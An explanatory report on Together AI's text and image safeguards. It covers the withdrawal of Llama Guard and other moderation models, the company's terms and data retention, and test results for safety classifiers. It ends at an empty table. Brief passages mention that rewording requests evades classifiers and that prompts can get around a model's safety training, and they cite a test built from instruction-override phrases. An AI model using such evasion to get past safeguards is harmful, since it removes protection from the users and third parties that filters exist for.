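# Together AI's safeguards for the open models it hosts, including Llama Guard

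## What Together AI hosts and which moderation tools it has offered

Together AI runs AI models in its data centres and sells access to them. Other organisations released most of these models for anyone to download. From 2023 Together AI also offered moderation models, which label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The best known were Meta's Llama Guard models. On 25 August 2026 Together AI removed the last of them from its shared service, so a customer who wants a text filter there now has to set one up. An image filter and the company's terms of service remain.

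Vipul Ved Prakash (chief executive), Ce Zhang (chief technology officer), Percy Liang and Chris Ré founded Together AI in June 2022, according to *Together AI*, a profile for investors (Zhou, 2024). Prakash had previously written an open-source spam filter and started a company, Cloudmark, to sell it. The founders wanted an alternative to AI controlled by a few large corporations. By March 2024, the platform had more than 45,000 registered developers. Together AI now advertises over 200 models for text, images, video, code and audio, and lists the coding company Cursor and The Washington Post as customers.

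### How hosting works

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, subject to its licence. Running a large model requires expensive graphics processors (GPUs), which customers of a host such as Together AI don't have to buy or manage themselves.

The cheapest way to start using a hosted model is serverless inference, in which customers share access to a model that the host already runs. Inference means running a trained model to get an output. The customer's program sends text through an API, an interface that lets one program make requests of another, and the customer pays per token, which is a word or part of a word. Together AI's *Available models* listed Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 25 October 2026 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with no minimum spend.

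A dedicated endpoint is a model running on hardware that only one customer uses. Together AI charges by the minute for an on-demand endpoint, which the customer can start and stop, and by the month for a reserved one.

The company also sells fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples the customer uploads. The customer can then download the resulting model or serve it on a dedicated endpoint. Fine-tuning can weaken the safety training that makes many chat models decline harmful requests. A moderation model is separate from the chat model and checks its inputs or outputs, so a host can add one to any text model it serves, however that model was trained.

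### GPT-JT-Moderation-6B

Together AI built its first moderation tool itself and released it on 10 March 2023 as part of OpenChatKit, a free kit for building chatbots. The kit came with training data that Together AI had made with the open-data group LAION and the company Ontocord. Together AI's *Announcing OpenChatKit* (2023) lists four parts: a 20-billion-parameter chat model, recipes for fine-tuning it, a system for looking up documents, and a 6-billion-parameter moderation model, GPT-JT-Moderation-6B. The moderation model was based on GPT-JT, which Together AI's *Releasing GPT-JT powered by open-source AI* (2022) described as better at classification than most models with over 100 billion parameters.

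The moderation model ran alongside the chat model and sorted each question into one of five classes: "casual", "possibly needs caution", "probably needs caution", "needs caution" and "needs intervention". By default, the chatbot refused only questions classed as "needs intervention" and answered the rest, including those marked "needs caution".

Together AI's *GPT-JT-Moderation-6B v1*, the model's card on the sharing site Hugging Face, illustrates the moderation scale with examples. It rates "I want to call in sick" as casual and "I hate my job and I don't want to go there" as possibly needing caution. It rates "we should do something about these people", a remark that is ambiguous on its own, as needing intervention in a conversation that mentions Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

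Together AI wrote in the announcement that the model checked the user's question, but on the model card that the model checked both the question and the chatbot's answer, and could replace the answer with a notice that the chatbot was unable to help. The company called the model a baseline for others to adapt and warned that it could miss harmful content and flag harmless content. It also advised developers who fine-tuned the chat model to consider fine-tuning the moderation model, since a chatbot for a new subject gets questions that the moderation model wasn't trained on.

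### Llama Guard and the `safety_model` parameter

Nine months later, Together AI began offering an outside model, Meta's Llama Guard. This language model reads a prompt or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe. In *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023), published on 10 December, the company offered the 7-billion-parameter version in two ways.

A developer could call Llama Guard on its own by naming it as the model in a request and sending the text to check as an ordinary message. The verdict came back as the model's answer. This call didn't block anything itself, so the developer's own code had to read the verdict and then stop the message, warn the user or only log it.

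The other way was to attach Llama Guard to a request for a different model. The developer named the answering model as usual (in Together AI's example, a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters) and added a `safety_model` line naming Llama Guard. Together AI then ran Llama Guard alongside the answering model. The company advertised this option for all of the 100-plus open models it hosted at the time.

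The filter was optional, and a request without the extra line went through unfiltered. A business running a homework helper could use the filter to limit misuse by its users, but it couldn't stop a customer who wanted harmful output for himself, because he could leave the line out.

Together AI did not document what a customer received when the moderation model flagged something. *Create chat completion*, its API reference as it stood on 26 May 2026, defined `safety_model` as the name of the moderation model "used to validate tokens", but did not specify whether that meant the prompt, the answer or both. The reference listed five codes for why an answer ended, such as reaching the length limit or calling a tool, and six for errors, such as a bad request or an overloaded server, but none for flagged text. A response could also include a free-text warning, but Together AI did not connect warnings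 with moderation.

To show a polite refusal, a developer's code needs a reliable sign that the filter has acted, and here the developer could find one only by experiment. Streaming makes this problem worse because the API sends each token as the model produces it, so a filter that checks the finished answer flags it after the user has read the text.

Together AI referred customers to its list of moderation models for the possible values of `safety_model`. That list no longer includes any serverless models, so if the parameter is still in the API, customers have no serverless moderation model to set it to.

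Before then the company had hosted four more of Meta's guard models: Llama Guard 2, the text and vision versions of Llama Guard 3, and Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and classifies both text and images. Together AI's *Llama Guard 4 12B* listed a price of $0.20 per million tokens, or about a fiftieth of a cent to check an exchange of 1,000 tokens, so cost probably deterred few customers.

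### VirtueGuard

On 29 July 2025 Together AI added a commercial alternative, VirtueGuard, from the security company Virtue AI. Customers switched it on with the same `safety_model` parameter. The launch post, Together AI's *VirtueGuard* (2025), is full of figures, all of them the vendor's own:

- VirtueGuard responds in 8 milliseconds, against 400 or more for the filters of the big cloud providers.
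- Its F1 score is 89%, against 76% for Amazon's Bedrock and 81% for Microsoft's Azure. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful, with recall (R), the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), so a classifier needs both to score well.
- Its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, is 0.058, against 0.235 for Amazon. On those numbers VirtueGuard would flag about 58 of every 1,000 harmless messages and Amazon's filter 235.

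Together AI did not name the test data behind these figures, so readers cannot rerun the comparison or judge whether the test suited VirtueGuard. The post also refers to twelve categories of risk but lists only eleven.

In the post's example, a request to write a phishing email in the name of the user's bank, VirtueGuard returns a short structured record that a program can easily act on. The record has a `flagged` field with the value "true", the categories "Non-Violent Crimes" and "Privacy", a confidence score of 0.94 and a one-line explanation. The post does not specify whether customers who used VirtueGuard through `safety_model` also received this record, or only those who called the model directly.

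### The image filter

For images, unlike text, Together AI applies a built-in checker by default. It looks for NSFW ("not safe for work") content, a label that usually covers nudity, sex and gore. When a request triggers the checker, the customer gets error 422, "Unprocessable Entity". Together AI documented no equivalent signal for text moderation.

Customers can also turn the checker off by setting `disable_safety_checker` to true in the request. Together AI's guide to image settings places no conditions on this, although the company's terms forbid pornography. The filter therefore catches accidents and careless users, but anyone who has read the guide can turn it off. The guide doesn't define NSFW or give error rates.

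Two models are exempt from the check, FLUX Schnell Free and FLUX Pro. These exemptions may be outdated, since the company retired the free version of FLUX.1 Schnell in December 2025 and the original FLUX.1 Pro in October 2025.

### The removals

Together AI often retires models, usually with two or three weeks' notice and an email to the customers who use them. *Deprecations*, its running list of retired models, has the following dates for moderation models.

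| Moderation model | Maker | Removed from serverless inference |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-JT-Moderation-6B | Together AI | 22 August 2024 |
| Llama Guard 7B | Meta | 8 March 2025 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta | 23 December 2025 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | Meta | 25 February 2026 |
| Llama Guard 3 11B Vision | Meta | 25 February 2026 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Meta | 25 August 2026 |

VirtueGuard is not on the list, so the date Together AI removed it is unknown. The company had done so by 15 June 2026, when its *VirtueGuard Text Lite* page carried a notice that the model was not available on the serverless API.

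Customers can often keep using a popular chat model after it leaves serverless inference by starting an on-demand dedicated endpoint, but Together AI marks all six models in the table "No" for that option. In April 2026, Together AI's page *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision Turbo* still advertised on-demand endpoints for that model.

Together AI did not replace Llama Guard 4. The 25 August 2026 entry in its *Changelog* lists no replacement, though two days later the company named one for a DeepSeek chat model. In its catalogue of 25 October, Together AI wrote under "Moderation models" that it offered none on serverless inference. The changelog runs into November and lists no new moderation model.

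Neither the company's reasons for withdrawing them nor the number of customers who used them is public. Without the customer count, outsiders can't tell whether the last removal took protection away from thousands of applications or a handful. The pattern is consistent with routine cleanup, since a dozen other models were removed on the same day in February as Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 Vision. It is equally consistent with low demand or a decision to leave moderation to customers.

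### What customers can still do

The closest thing to a replacement is Tev1 4B Experimental, which Together AI added to serverless inference on 23 September 2026. The company made this small decision model by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. A developer sends a description of a situation, a question and between 2 and 24 labelled options. The model returns a single letter, which the developer's code matches to an option. It is intended for routing requests, classification and policy checks, so a developer could give it one of their own rules, a user's message and the options "allow" and "block". It costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with free output, which is about a fifth of what Llama Guard 4 cost.

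Tev1 is still a general tool, and Together AI lists it under chat models. Llama Guard was already trained on particular kinds of harm, but developers who use Tev1 have to write the rules themselves. It is unclear how well Tev1 would catch harmful text.

With Tev1 or any other classifier, the customer now does the wiring that `safety_model` used to do. The application sends the user's prompt to the classifier, reads the verdict, passes an acceptable prompt to the chat model, checks the answer in the same way and only then shows it. There are several ways to get a classifier to put in that loop:

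- **Rent a retired guard model.** Together AI leaves open a monthly reserved endpoint, which the customer has to request through a form.
- **Upload one.** Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download Llama Guard's weights. Together AI lets customers serve fine-tuned models that they upload from their own machines, from Hugging Face or from Amazon's S3 storage. Since February 2026 they can also package a model with its own software in a container and run that. Either way the customer pays for hardware instead of tokens, which suits a busy application much better than a small one.
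- **Train one.** Since September 2025 customers have been able to fine-tune most language models on Hugging Face with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and so could turn one into a classifier for their own rules.
- **Prompt a general model.** The developer writes the policy into the prompt and asks for a fixed form of answer. TritonAI, a service of the University of California San Diego, has a worked example for gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model for this purpose. The sample policy forbids requests for passwords or secret keys, and the model must return 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The same approach works with an ordinary chat model. In October 2026 Qwen3.5 9B cost $0.17 per million tokens of input on Together AI, slightly less than Llama Guard 4 had.
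- **Label outputs afterwards.** Together AI's evaluation service, which dates from July 2025, has a "classify" function in which one language model sorts the outputs of another. A developer can use it to measure how often an application produces harmful text, though it does not block an answer on its way to the user.

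## What Together's terms forbid and how they can be enforced

Together AI no longer runs a text filter on its shared service, so its main safeguard there is its terms of service, a contract that every customer accepts by using the service. The terms are dated 19 May 2026. According to ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of companies' terms, that update only added two sentences about slow bank payments to the version dated December 2025. In October, ConductAtlas recorded another change, which added a link to one more model licence. The date at the top stayed the same, so it does not reliably show whether the text has changed.

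Many AI companies list forbidden uses in a separate acceptable use policy. In 2023, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models looked at ten leading developers and found that all of them had published rules on what people may and may not do with their models (*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, 2024). Together AI does not appear to have a separate policy. Its rules on misuse take up a few lines in section 4 of its terms, although a customer can also sign an order form or addendum with further conditions.

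### What customers may not do

Customers may not use the service to communicate material that is libellous, obscene, pornographic or harmful to minors. They also may not communicate material that infringes intellectual property, constitutes or encourages a crime, or is otherwise unlawful. Another clause forbids any use that breaks the law, including export law.

The list does not name weapons, hacking, fraud or self-harm. This probably makes little difference for most serious misuse, since the general wording covers crimes such as using a model to steal passwords. The gap is in harmful but legal uses. If a customer generates thousands of invented personal stories to sway a local referendum, and this is legal where they live, nothing in section 4 clearly forbids it.

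The wording also suits a website that carries messages better than a model that writes them, because it bans using the service "to communicate any message or material". If a customer asks a model how to make a poison and reads the answer alone, it is debatable whether they have communicated anything. Clause 3.1 partly addresses this by making customers responsible for the model's outputs as well as their own prompts, and for ensuring that both comply with the agreement.

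Other restrictions are so broad that ordinary use would break them. Customers may not send Together AI medical or financial information "of any nature", which, read literally, covers a pupil who tells a homework chatbot about a broken arm. The company presumably doesn't suspend anyone for that, so the contract is a poor guide to what it enforces.

Together AI bans pornography, but any customer can switch off the image filter with one setting. Honest customers have reasons to do so, because a nudity filter can wrongly block a medical drawing or a classical painting, and the ban still applies to whatever they generate afterwards. When the filter is off, though, Together AI relies on the customer's promise instead of a check that it could make itself.

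### Responsibility, monitoring and suspension

A business whose own users type the prompts is responsible for what those users enter and for the outputs they get. It must also promptly tell Together AI about any misuse it knows of or suspects.

Under clause 1.4, Together AI "may monitor" a customer's use to check that it complies with the agreement, but nothing in the terms requires the company to do so.

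Together AI can suspend a customer or end the agreement if it determines that the customer has breached the terms, if the law requires it, or if it needs to prevent a credible risk of harm or liability to itself or others. The last ground doesn't require a breach, so the company could probably use it against the referendum campaign above. It could also use it to drop a customer just because the customer might get it sued. The company agrees to make reasonable efforts to give written notice first. The terms do not describe any appeal.

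The agreement gives no rights to third parties, so the target of a harassment campaign written with one of Together AI's models cannot rely on it to demand a suspension. Copyright holders can send takedown notices to an agent and email address that Together AI names, following the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The terms contain no equivalent address for reporting fraud, harassment or other abuse.

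### When a model comes with its own rules

A hosted model's licence may contain its own rules, and clause 2.4 makes the customer responsible for complying with them. If a model's terms conflict with Together AI's, the model's terms prevail.

Conflicts between a licence and Together AI's terms should be rare. A customer can obey both if the licence is stricter, and Together AI's ban still applies to anything the licence doesn't cover. The clause would matter if a licence expressly allowed something that Together AI forbids.

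On 22 October 2026, Together AI removed Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from serverless inference but kept it on dedicated endpoints. It recommended another Meta model, Muse Glimmer 30B, as the replacement.

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* applies to anyone who accesses or uses the model, and the later *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*, listed in ScanCode LicenseDB, has the same condition. A customer who only rents a Llama model from a host therefore seems to have agreed to Meta's policy as well.

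Meta released Muse Glimmer, by contrast, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. The licence does not restrict what anyone uses the software for. Its conditions mostly apply to people who pass the software on, who must keep the copyright notices. Stanford CRFM (2024) lists several Apache-licensed models among those with no acceptable use policy.

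Now suppose that a customer asks each model for a phishing email in the name of a bank.

- **Llama 3.3 70B on a dedicated endpoint.** The customer has to comply with both Together AI's terms and Meta's policy. Together AI can suspend the account, because the email would further a crime. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaches it, at least under Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, which covers a close relative of this model. It is unclear what that would mean for somebody who never downloaded the weights.
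- **Muse Glimmer 30B on serverless inference.** Only Together AI's terms restrict what the customer may generate. They forbid the email just the same, and Together AI can suspend the account. Meta has no use policy to invoke.

Apache 2.0 gives people permission to run the model, but it doesn't oblige any company to run it for them. So if the customer argued that the licence permits every use and therefore overrides Together AI's ban, the argument would look weak.

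A customer who sends Llama a request that is legal but prohibited by Meta's policy breaks that policy and, through clause 2.4, arguably Together AI's terms too, which gives Together AI a breach to act on. A customer who sends the same request to Muse Glimmer may have broken no rules, and Together AI would have to cite a credible risk of harm to act. A customer who followed Together AI's advice in October and moved to Muse Glimmer is therefore no longer bound by that policy, even though the host and developer are the same.

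Meta's larger model, Muse Spark Open, has its own "Muse Model License". Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes limited commercial terms under which many developers can use the model for free. Together AI links to this licence at the end of its terms, along with those for Llama and Google's Gemma, but not to the licences for the DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot models it also hosts.

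A customer who breaks a model's terms can also lose some legal protection. Together AI agrees to defend customers against certain US intellectual property claims, up to $1 million, but not if the claim arises from a violation of the model's terms.

However, a model's developer will rarely find out about a breach. Together AI's *Privacy and security* assures customers that the company runs third-party models on its own infrastructure and that the models' developers cannot see any requests. The exceptions are "passthrough" models, for which Together AI forwards the request to an outside provider. For the rest, Meta or any other developer would have to hear about misuse from Together AI, a victim or a journalist. Together AI often would not have the text of the requests either.

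### What zero data retention leaves to check

Under its zero data retention setting, Together AI does not keep prompts and outputs after processing them. The setting is on by default for new organisations, according to the company's *Zero data retention*. The text passes through memory and temporary caches while the model answers, but the company does not write it to permanent storage. This default is recent. According to a copy of Together AI's *Privacy and security* from 23 September 2026, the company then stored prompts and answers unless an administrator turned storage off.

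With the setting on, Together AI keeps account and billing details and usage records for requests, such as the number of tokens, the model and the time. It also keeps the files that customers upload for fine-tuning until the customers delete them. The company could therefore inspect a harmful training set more easily than a harmful conversation.

Clause 7.4 of Together's terms lets the company use metadata and system logs to monitor for abuse, but excludes the customer's content from that data. A stolen access key might show up in the metadata as a hundredfold jump in traffic overnight, and a script as a request of the same length every two seconds. But metadata can't distinguish a phishing email from a harmless one with the same number of tokens.

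Together AI also promises not to use this data in a way that identifies the customer, so it seems unable to use the data as grounds for suspending an account. It may rely instead on its general right under clause 1.4 to monitor use, but the terms don't explain how the two clauses interact.

Together AI's documents don't settle whether it could scan text during processing and then discard it. Clause 3.2 excludes using content for any purpose "beyond the time required to process the specific request", which seems to allow a classifier that reads a prompt during processing and keeps only a label. But the clause also excludes "secondary purposes" except as needed to provide the service, and a customer could argue that checking for misuse is one of them. Neither of the company's two privacy pages mentions scanning for abuse. Together AI says it does not "layer censorship on top" of the third-party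 models it hosts, which suggests that it doesn't block text by default.

Zero data retention would limit any investigation of misuse discovered later. Together AI's December 2025 privacy policy allows it to disclose personal data in response to valid requests from public authorities, or to investigate possible wrongdoing. But the company warns customers that it cannot retrieve content processed under zero data retention. The police could learn who held an account, and perhaps which models that person used and when, but could not get the conversation from Together AI.

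Some AI developers are more cautious about this trade-off. According to *Zero data retention*, the French developer Mistral asks customers to apply for the setting with a legitimate reason, and it may refuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that it has to keep prompts and outputs for a while because espionage and extortion campaigns can be detected only across many requests. It deletes them after 30 days, unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. If Anthropic is right, a host that scanned each request separately and kept nothing would miss these campaigns.

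OpenAI is trying to detect misuse and keep customers' data private. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was testing a system that looks for misuse across related requests while the data stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or with OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* adds that the company sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. Together AI's privacy pages describe nothing similar.

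### Limits on outside testing

Together AI's terms may hinder outside researchers who want to check how well its safeguards work. Clause 4.3 forbids customers to "engage in competitive analysis or benchmarking", or to probe or test the service's vulnerability.

How much this rules out depends on whether "competitive" applies to both analysis and benchmarking or only to analysis. If it applies to both, the clause doesn't stop a university from measuring how often a hosted model answers harmful requests. Otherwise, it covers every benchmark. Together AI sells an evaluation service, so it presumably doesn't object to all measurement. The ban on vulnerability testing is also ambiguous, because a prompt that gets around a model's safety training exposes a weakness in the model and not necessarily in Together AI's systems. The terms make no exception for safety research.

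Together AI's approved route for reporting security flaws is a private programme on HackerOne, a site where companies receive such reports from outside researchers. The programme's description covers security vulnerabilities, and it's not clear that a harmful answer or a weak image filter would count as one.

The restriction matters less for tests of the models themselves, because a researcher can download an open-weight model and test it elsewhere. But tests of Together AI's own image checker, or of how `safety_model` handled a flagged answer, have to run on Together AI's service and are therefore subject to its terms.

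### How often Together AI enforces the rules

The terms let Together AI act against misuse, but they don't show how often it does. To judge enforcement, an outsider would need to know how many accounts the company has suspended for misuse, how many reports it has received, and how many cases it found on its own. The terms don't require it to publish these figures.

When Stanford CRFM surveyed ten developers in 2023, only three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Together AI discloses that it may monitor and suspend, and it promises to try to give notice but doesn't promise to give reasons.

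Even a count of suspensions would be hard to interpret, because Together AI does not keep many customers' prompts and outputs. A low number could mean that misuse is rare or that the company seldom sees it.

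## How Llama Guard classifies text and how well it performs in tests

Any classifier a customer sets up will make mistakes. Researchers have often tested Llama Guard, the classifier Together AI offered longest. It does reasonably well on the harms Meta trained it to recognise and much worse on others. When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good classifier flags are harmless.

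### From conversation to verdict

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe the method behind the first version, which later versions kept. The developer's software fills in a text template with four parts:

1. an instruction to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's
2. a numbered list of hazard categories, with descriptions if the developer wants them
3. the conversation
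4. the form that the verdict must take.

Llama Guard then continues the text, as any language model does, by writing either "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it lists the codes of the categories that the message violates on the next line.

In an example from Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a user asks what colour the sky is and the chatbot answers that it's blue. The correct verdict is the single word "safe". In the original paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is "safe", but the answer is "unsafe" with the code O3, which stood for criminal planning.

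A filter that checked only prompts would have let the tiger exchange through. The developer leaves the chatbot's answer out of the template when checking a prompt, but includes both when checking an answer, because an answer like "yes, twice a day" could be harmless or dangerous depending on the question.

According to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces Meta's description of the model, checking prompts stops harmful content before the chat model responds. Checking answers gives the chat model a chance to handle a bad question well, for example by declining it. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts prevented more violations than checking answers but also led to more refusals.

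Llama Guard, like other language models, assigns a probability to each possible next word. Developers can use the probability that its first word is "unsafe" as a score between 0 and 1. If a message scores 0.3, a developer with a threshold of 0.2 flags it, while one with a threshold of 0.5 lets it through. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found no clear evidence that Llama Guard's probability scores are calibrated, so a score of 0.9 should not be read as a 90% chance of harm. Developers therefore have to set the threshold by testing it on labelled messages from their own application.

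Meta built the first version of Llama Guard from Llama 2 7B. It took opening prompts from a dataset that Anthropic released, used one of its own models to answer them, and asked its in-house testers to label the 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses. The categories were uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and only 89 about suicide or self-harm.

In some of Llama Guard's training examples, Meta deleted the violated category from the list in the prompt and changed the correct verdict to "safe". This trained the model to apply the list it was given instead of a general idea of harm. A developer can therefore remove a category or describe a new one without retraining the model.

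### How the categories and inputs changed

| Version | Built from | Hazard categories | Input |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama Guard 7B | Llama 2 7B | 6 | Text |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | Llama 3 | 11 | Text |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | Text |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Llama 4 Scout | 14 | Text and images |

Meta also made a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 and an 11-billion-parameter version that handled images. It built Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, a larger model whose expert layers each have one shared component and sixteen specialised ones. Meta removed the specialised components and trained the remaining model on Llama Guard 3's training data plus new multilingual and multi-image examples.

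Thirteen of the current categories come from a list by the industry consortium MLCommons:

- **S1 to S4:** violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation
- **S5 to S8:** defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property
- **S9 to S13:** indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections.

Meta added S14, code interpreter abuse, for chatbots that can run code.

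A phishing email falls under S2, which includes fraud and scams. A campaign of invented personal stories about a local referendum would probably not fall under S13, which covers false information about electoral systems and processes, such as the date of a vote. S6 is too broad for a health information service, which would have to delete or rewrite the category because in Meta's template it covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice.

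Meta trained the first version of Llama Guard only on English examples. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* lists eight supported languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Meta tested Llama Guard 4 in the same languages, but says in its prompt guide that the text should be in English and leaves testing in other languages to developers.

Llama Guard 4 classifies images together with the accompanying text. It does not support AI-generated images, so it could not replace the checker that Together AI applies to the output of its image models.

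### Meta's own test results

Meta tested Llama Guard 4 on an in-house set of chatbot answers. F1, as before, combines precision and recall.

| Llama Guard 4 on Meta's test set | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% |

So on Meta's own figures, the model missed about three in ten harmful answers in English and more than half in the other languages.

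The card for Llama Guard 3 reports much better results on an earlier in-house set of English answers, with a recall of 93%, a false positive rate of 4% and an F1 of 94%. But Meta also ran Llama Guard 3 on the newer set, where Llama Guard 4 beat it by 8 points, which puts the older model's F1 there at about 53%. The newer set may contain harder examples, and Meta's averages on it give every category equal weight, so weak results in rare categories count for more.

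Earlier versions' scores also varied between tests. According to Featherless' *Meta Llama Guard 2 8B*, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 91.5% on one of Meta's internal sets, and 87.7% on the test for Llama Guard 3. Figures from different sets can't be compared, and an in-house test favours a model trained on the same definitions of harm. Meta left competitors out of its Llama Guard 4 results for this reason.

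The first version of Llama Guard scored higher on Meta's own prompts than on outside data. Inan and colleagues measured its performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on Meta's prompts and 0.847 on 1,680 prompts from OpenAI, just below OpenAI's own moderation tool. On ToxicChat, about 10,000 samples from real conversations between users and chatbots, it scored 0.626, compared with 0.588 for OpenAI's tool.

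### Harms outside the trained categories

Kang and colleagues ran a much broader test of 19 classifiers. They collected more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, extracted over 1,000 rules, and used language models with weak safety training to write examples that violated those rules. For each harmful example they also generated a harmless one on the same topic, so a classifier couldn't do well just by spotting suspicious words. The full set has over 100,000 items.

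The table compares the recall of Llama Guard 4 with that of IBM's Granite Guardian 3B, which has a quarter as many parameters.

| Source of the rules | Llama Guard 4 | Granite Guardian 3B |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Cybersecurity | 76% | 90% |
| Law | 66% | 74% |
| Finance | 61% | 86% |
| Code generation | 29% | 55% |
| Education | 23% | 84% |
| EU AI Act | 4% | 79% |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 3% | 88% |

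Llama Guard 4 did best on cybersecurity, which its categories cover directly. Its low recall on GDPR violations is partly because the test and the model use different policies. For example, none of the categories from S1 to S14 covers a company that breaks data protection law by keeping customer records too long. This difference can't fully explain the low recall, because Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of the GDPR violations with a shorter list of categories.

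High recall can also be misleading. In law, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 66% but an F1 of 57%, which implies a precision of roughly 50%. Half of the items were harmless, so flagging items at random would have been about as precise.

Virtue AI, which sells the rival classifier VirtueGuard, employs some of the researchers who wrote the benchmark and helped to fund the work. VirtueGuard was not among the 19 models tested, but the company still benefits from evidence that general-purpose filters miss specialised harms.

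People can also evade classifiers on purpose by rewording a request, so recall on ordinary examples overstates protection against a determined user.

### False alarms and other languages

Llama Guard seems to make fewer mistakes on harmless text, at least when the text is ordinary. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that a Llama Guard model rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. A thousand of the prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke needless refusals.

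*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on harmless prompts containing one, two or three phrases typical of attempts to override a model's instructions. The model flagged none of the prompts with one or two phrases and 2.65% (three prompts) of those with three. This was probably an easy test for Llama Guard, since overriding instructions is not one of its hazard categories.

Medical questions are harder for Llama Guard to classify. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 blocked more than 98% of harmful queries, but it also blocked 64 harmless clinical ones, a false positive rate of 6.4%.

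Llama Guard has a more serious weakness in languages that Meta didn't train it for. In *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers ten African languages, the dedicated safety classifiers, including Llama Guard, averaged 0.33 or less on a scale where 1 is perfect, while strong general-purpose models kept much of their English performance.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a rival system, reports an average F1 of 41.7% for Llama Guard 4 on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages. The model scored only 37.6% in English, so language can't be the main cause of the low average. The cause is probably that the test counts insults and swearing as toxic, whereas Llama Guard has no general category for them.

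### Classifiers that follow a customer's own policy

A developer whose rules don't match Meta's categories can use a model that takes a written policy as input. OpenAI released two of these in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. Llama Guard also accepts custom categories, but gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before it gives a label. The developer can read this reasoning to see why the model flagged a message, and can change the rules by editing the policy.

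OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes an internal test in which a model had to apply several policies at once and was counted as correct only if it got all of them right. The larger model did so 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a general model. The larger model's F1 score on ToxicChat was 79.3%, which can't be compared with the first Llama Guard's 0.626 because that is a different measure.

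OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples could do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's reasoning also takes time and computing power. With a similar internal model, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which content the model should check, and sometimes runs that slower check while the user is already reading the answer.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow policies like those a business might write. Each of its 1,000 conversations came with three policies of increasing difficulty, and models had to identify exactly which rules were broken.

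| Policy | Average number of rules | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | GPT-5.5 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Independent rules | 16 | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 29 | 2.0% | 35.3% |
| The same kinds of rules in unfamiliar terms | 33 | 0.2% | 12.9% |

This is a strict standard, because a model that finds five of six broken rules gets no credit. A filter that only decides whether to block a message could work with an imperfect list. AI models wrote the conversations and policies, though human experts checked a sample.

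The score for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b in the second row rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when the researchers organised the relevant parts of the policy in advance and asked about one rule at a time. The model could often apply each rule but failed to combine them. A developer can get some of this benefit by splitting up a long policy, but must then run the classifier 29 times instead of once.

Giving a classifier a written policy seems to help it detect harms specific to a job. In *SafePro* (2026), a test of unsafe professional tasks, gpt-oss-safeguard, which uses such a policy, detected 50.5% on average, compared with 10.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories.

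gpt-oss-safeguard may raise more false alarms. *Exstill* (2026) found that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flagged 90.5% of the thousand hardest prompts in OR-Bench, which sound toxic but aren't. The model has no default policy, as *AprielGuard* (2025) points out, so testers have to write one, and some of the false alarms may be due to that policy rather than the model. *Exstill* also found that Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 F1 points lower in English than a classifier a third of its size. Its authors were promoting their own classifiers.

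### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 requests, 0.5% of them harmful, and its filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 4%. These numbers are illustrative, since Together AI has not published the share of harmful requests on its service.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
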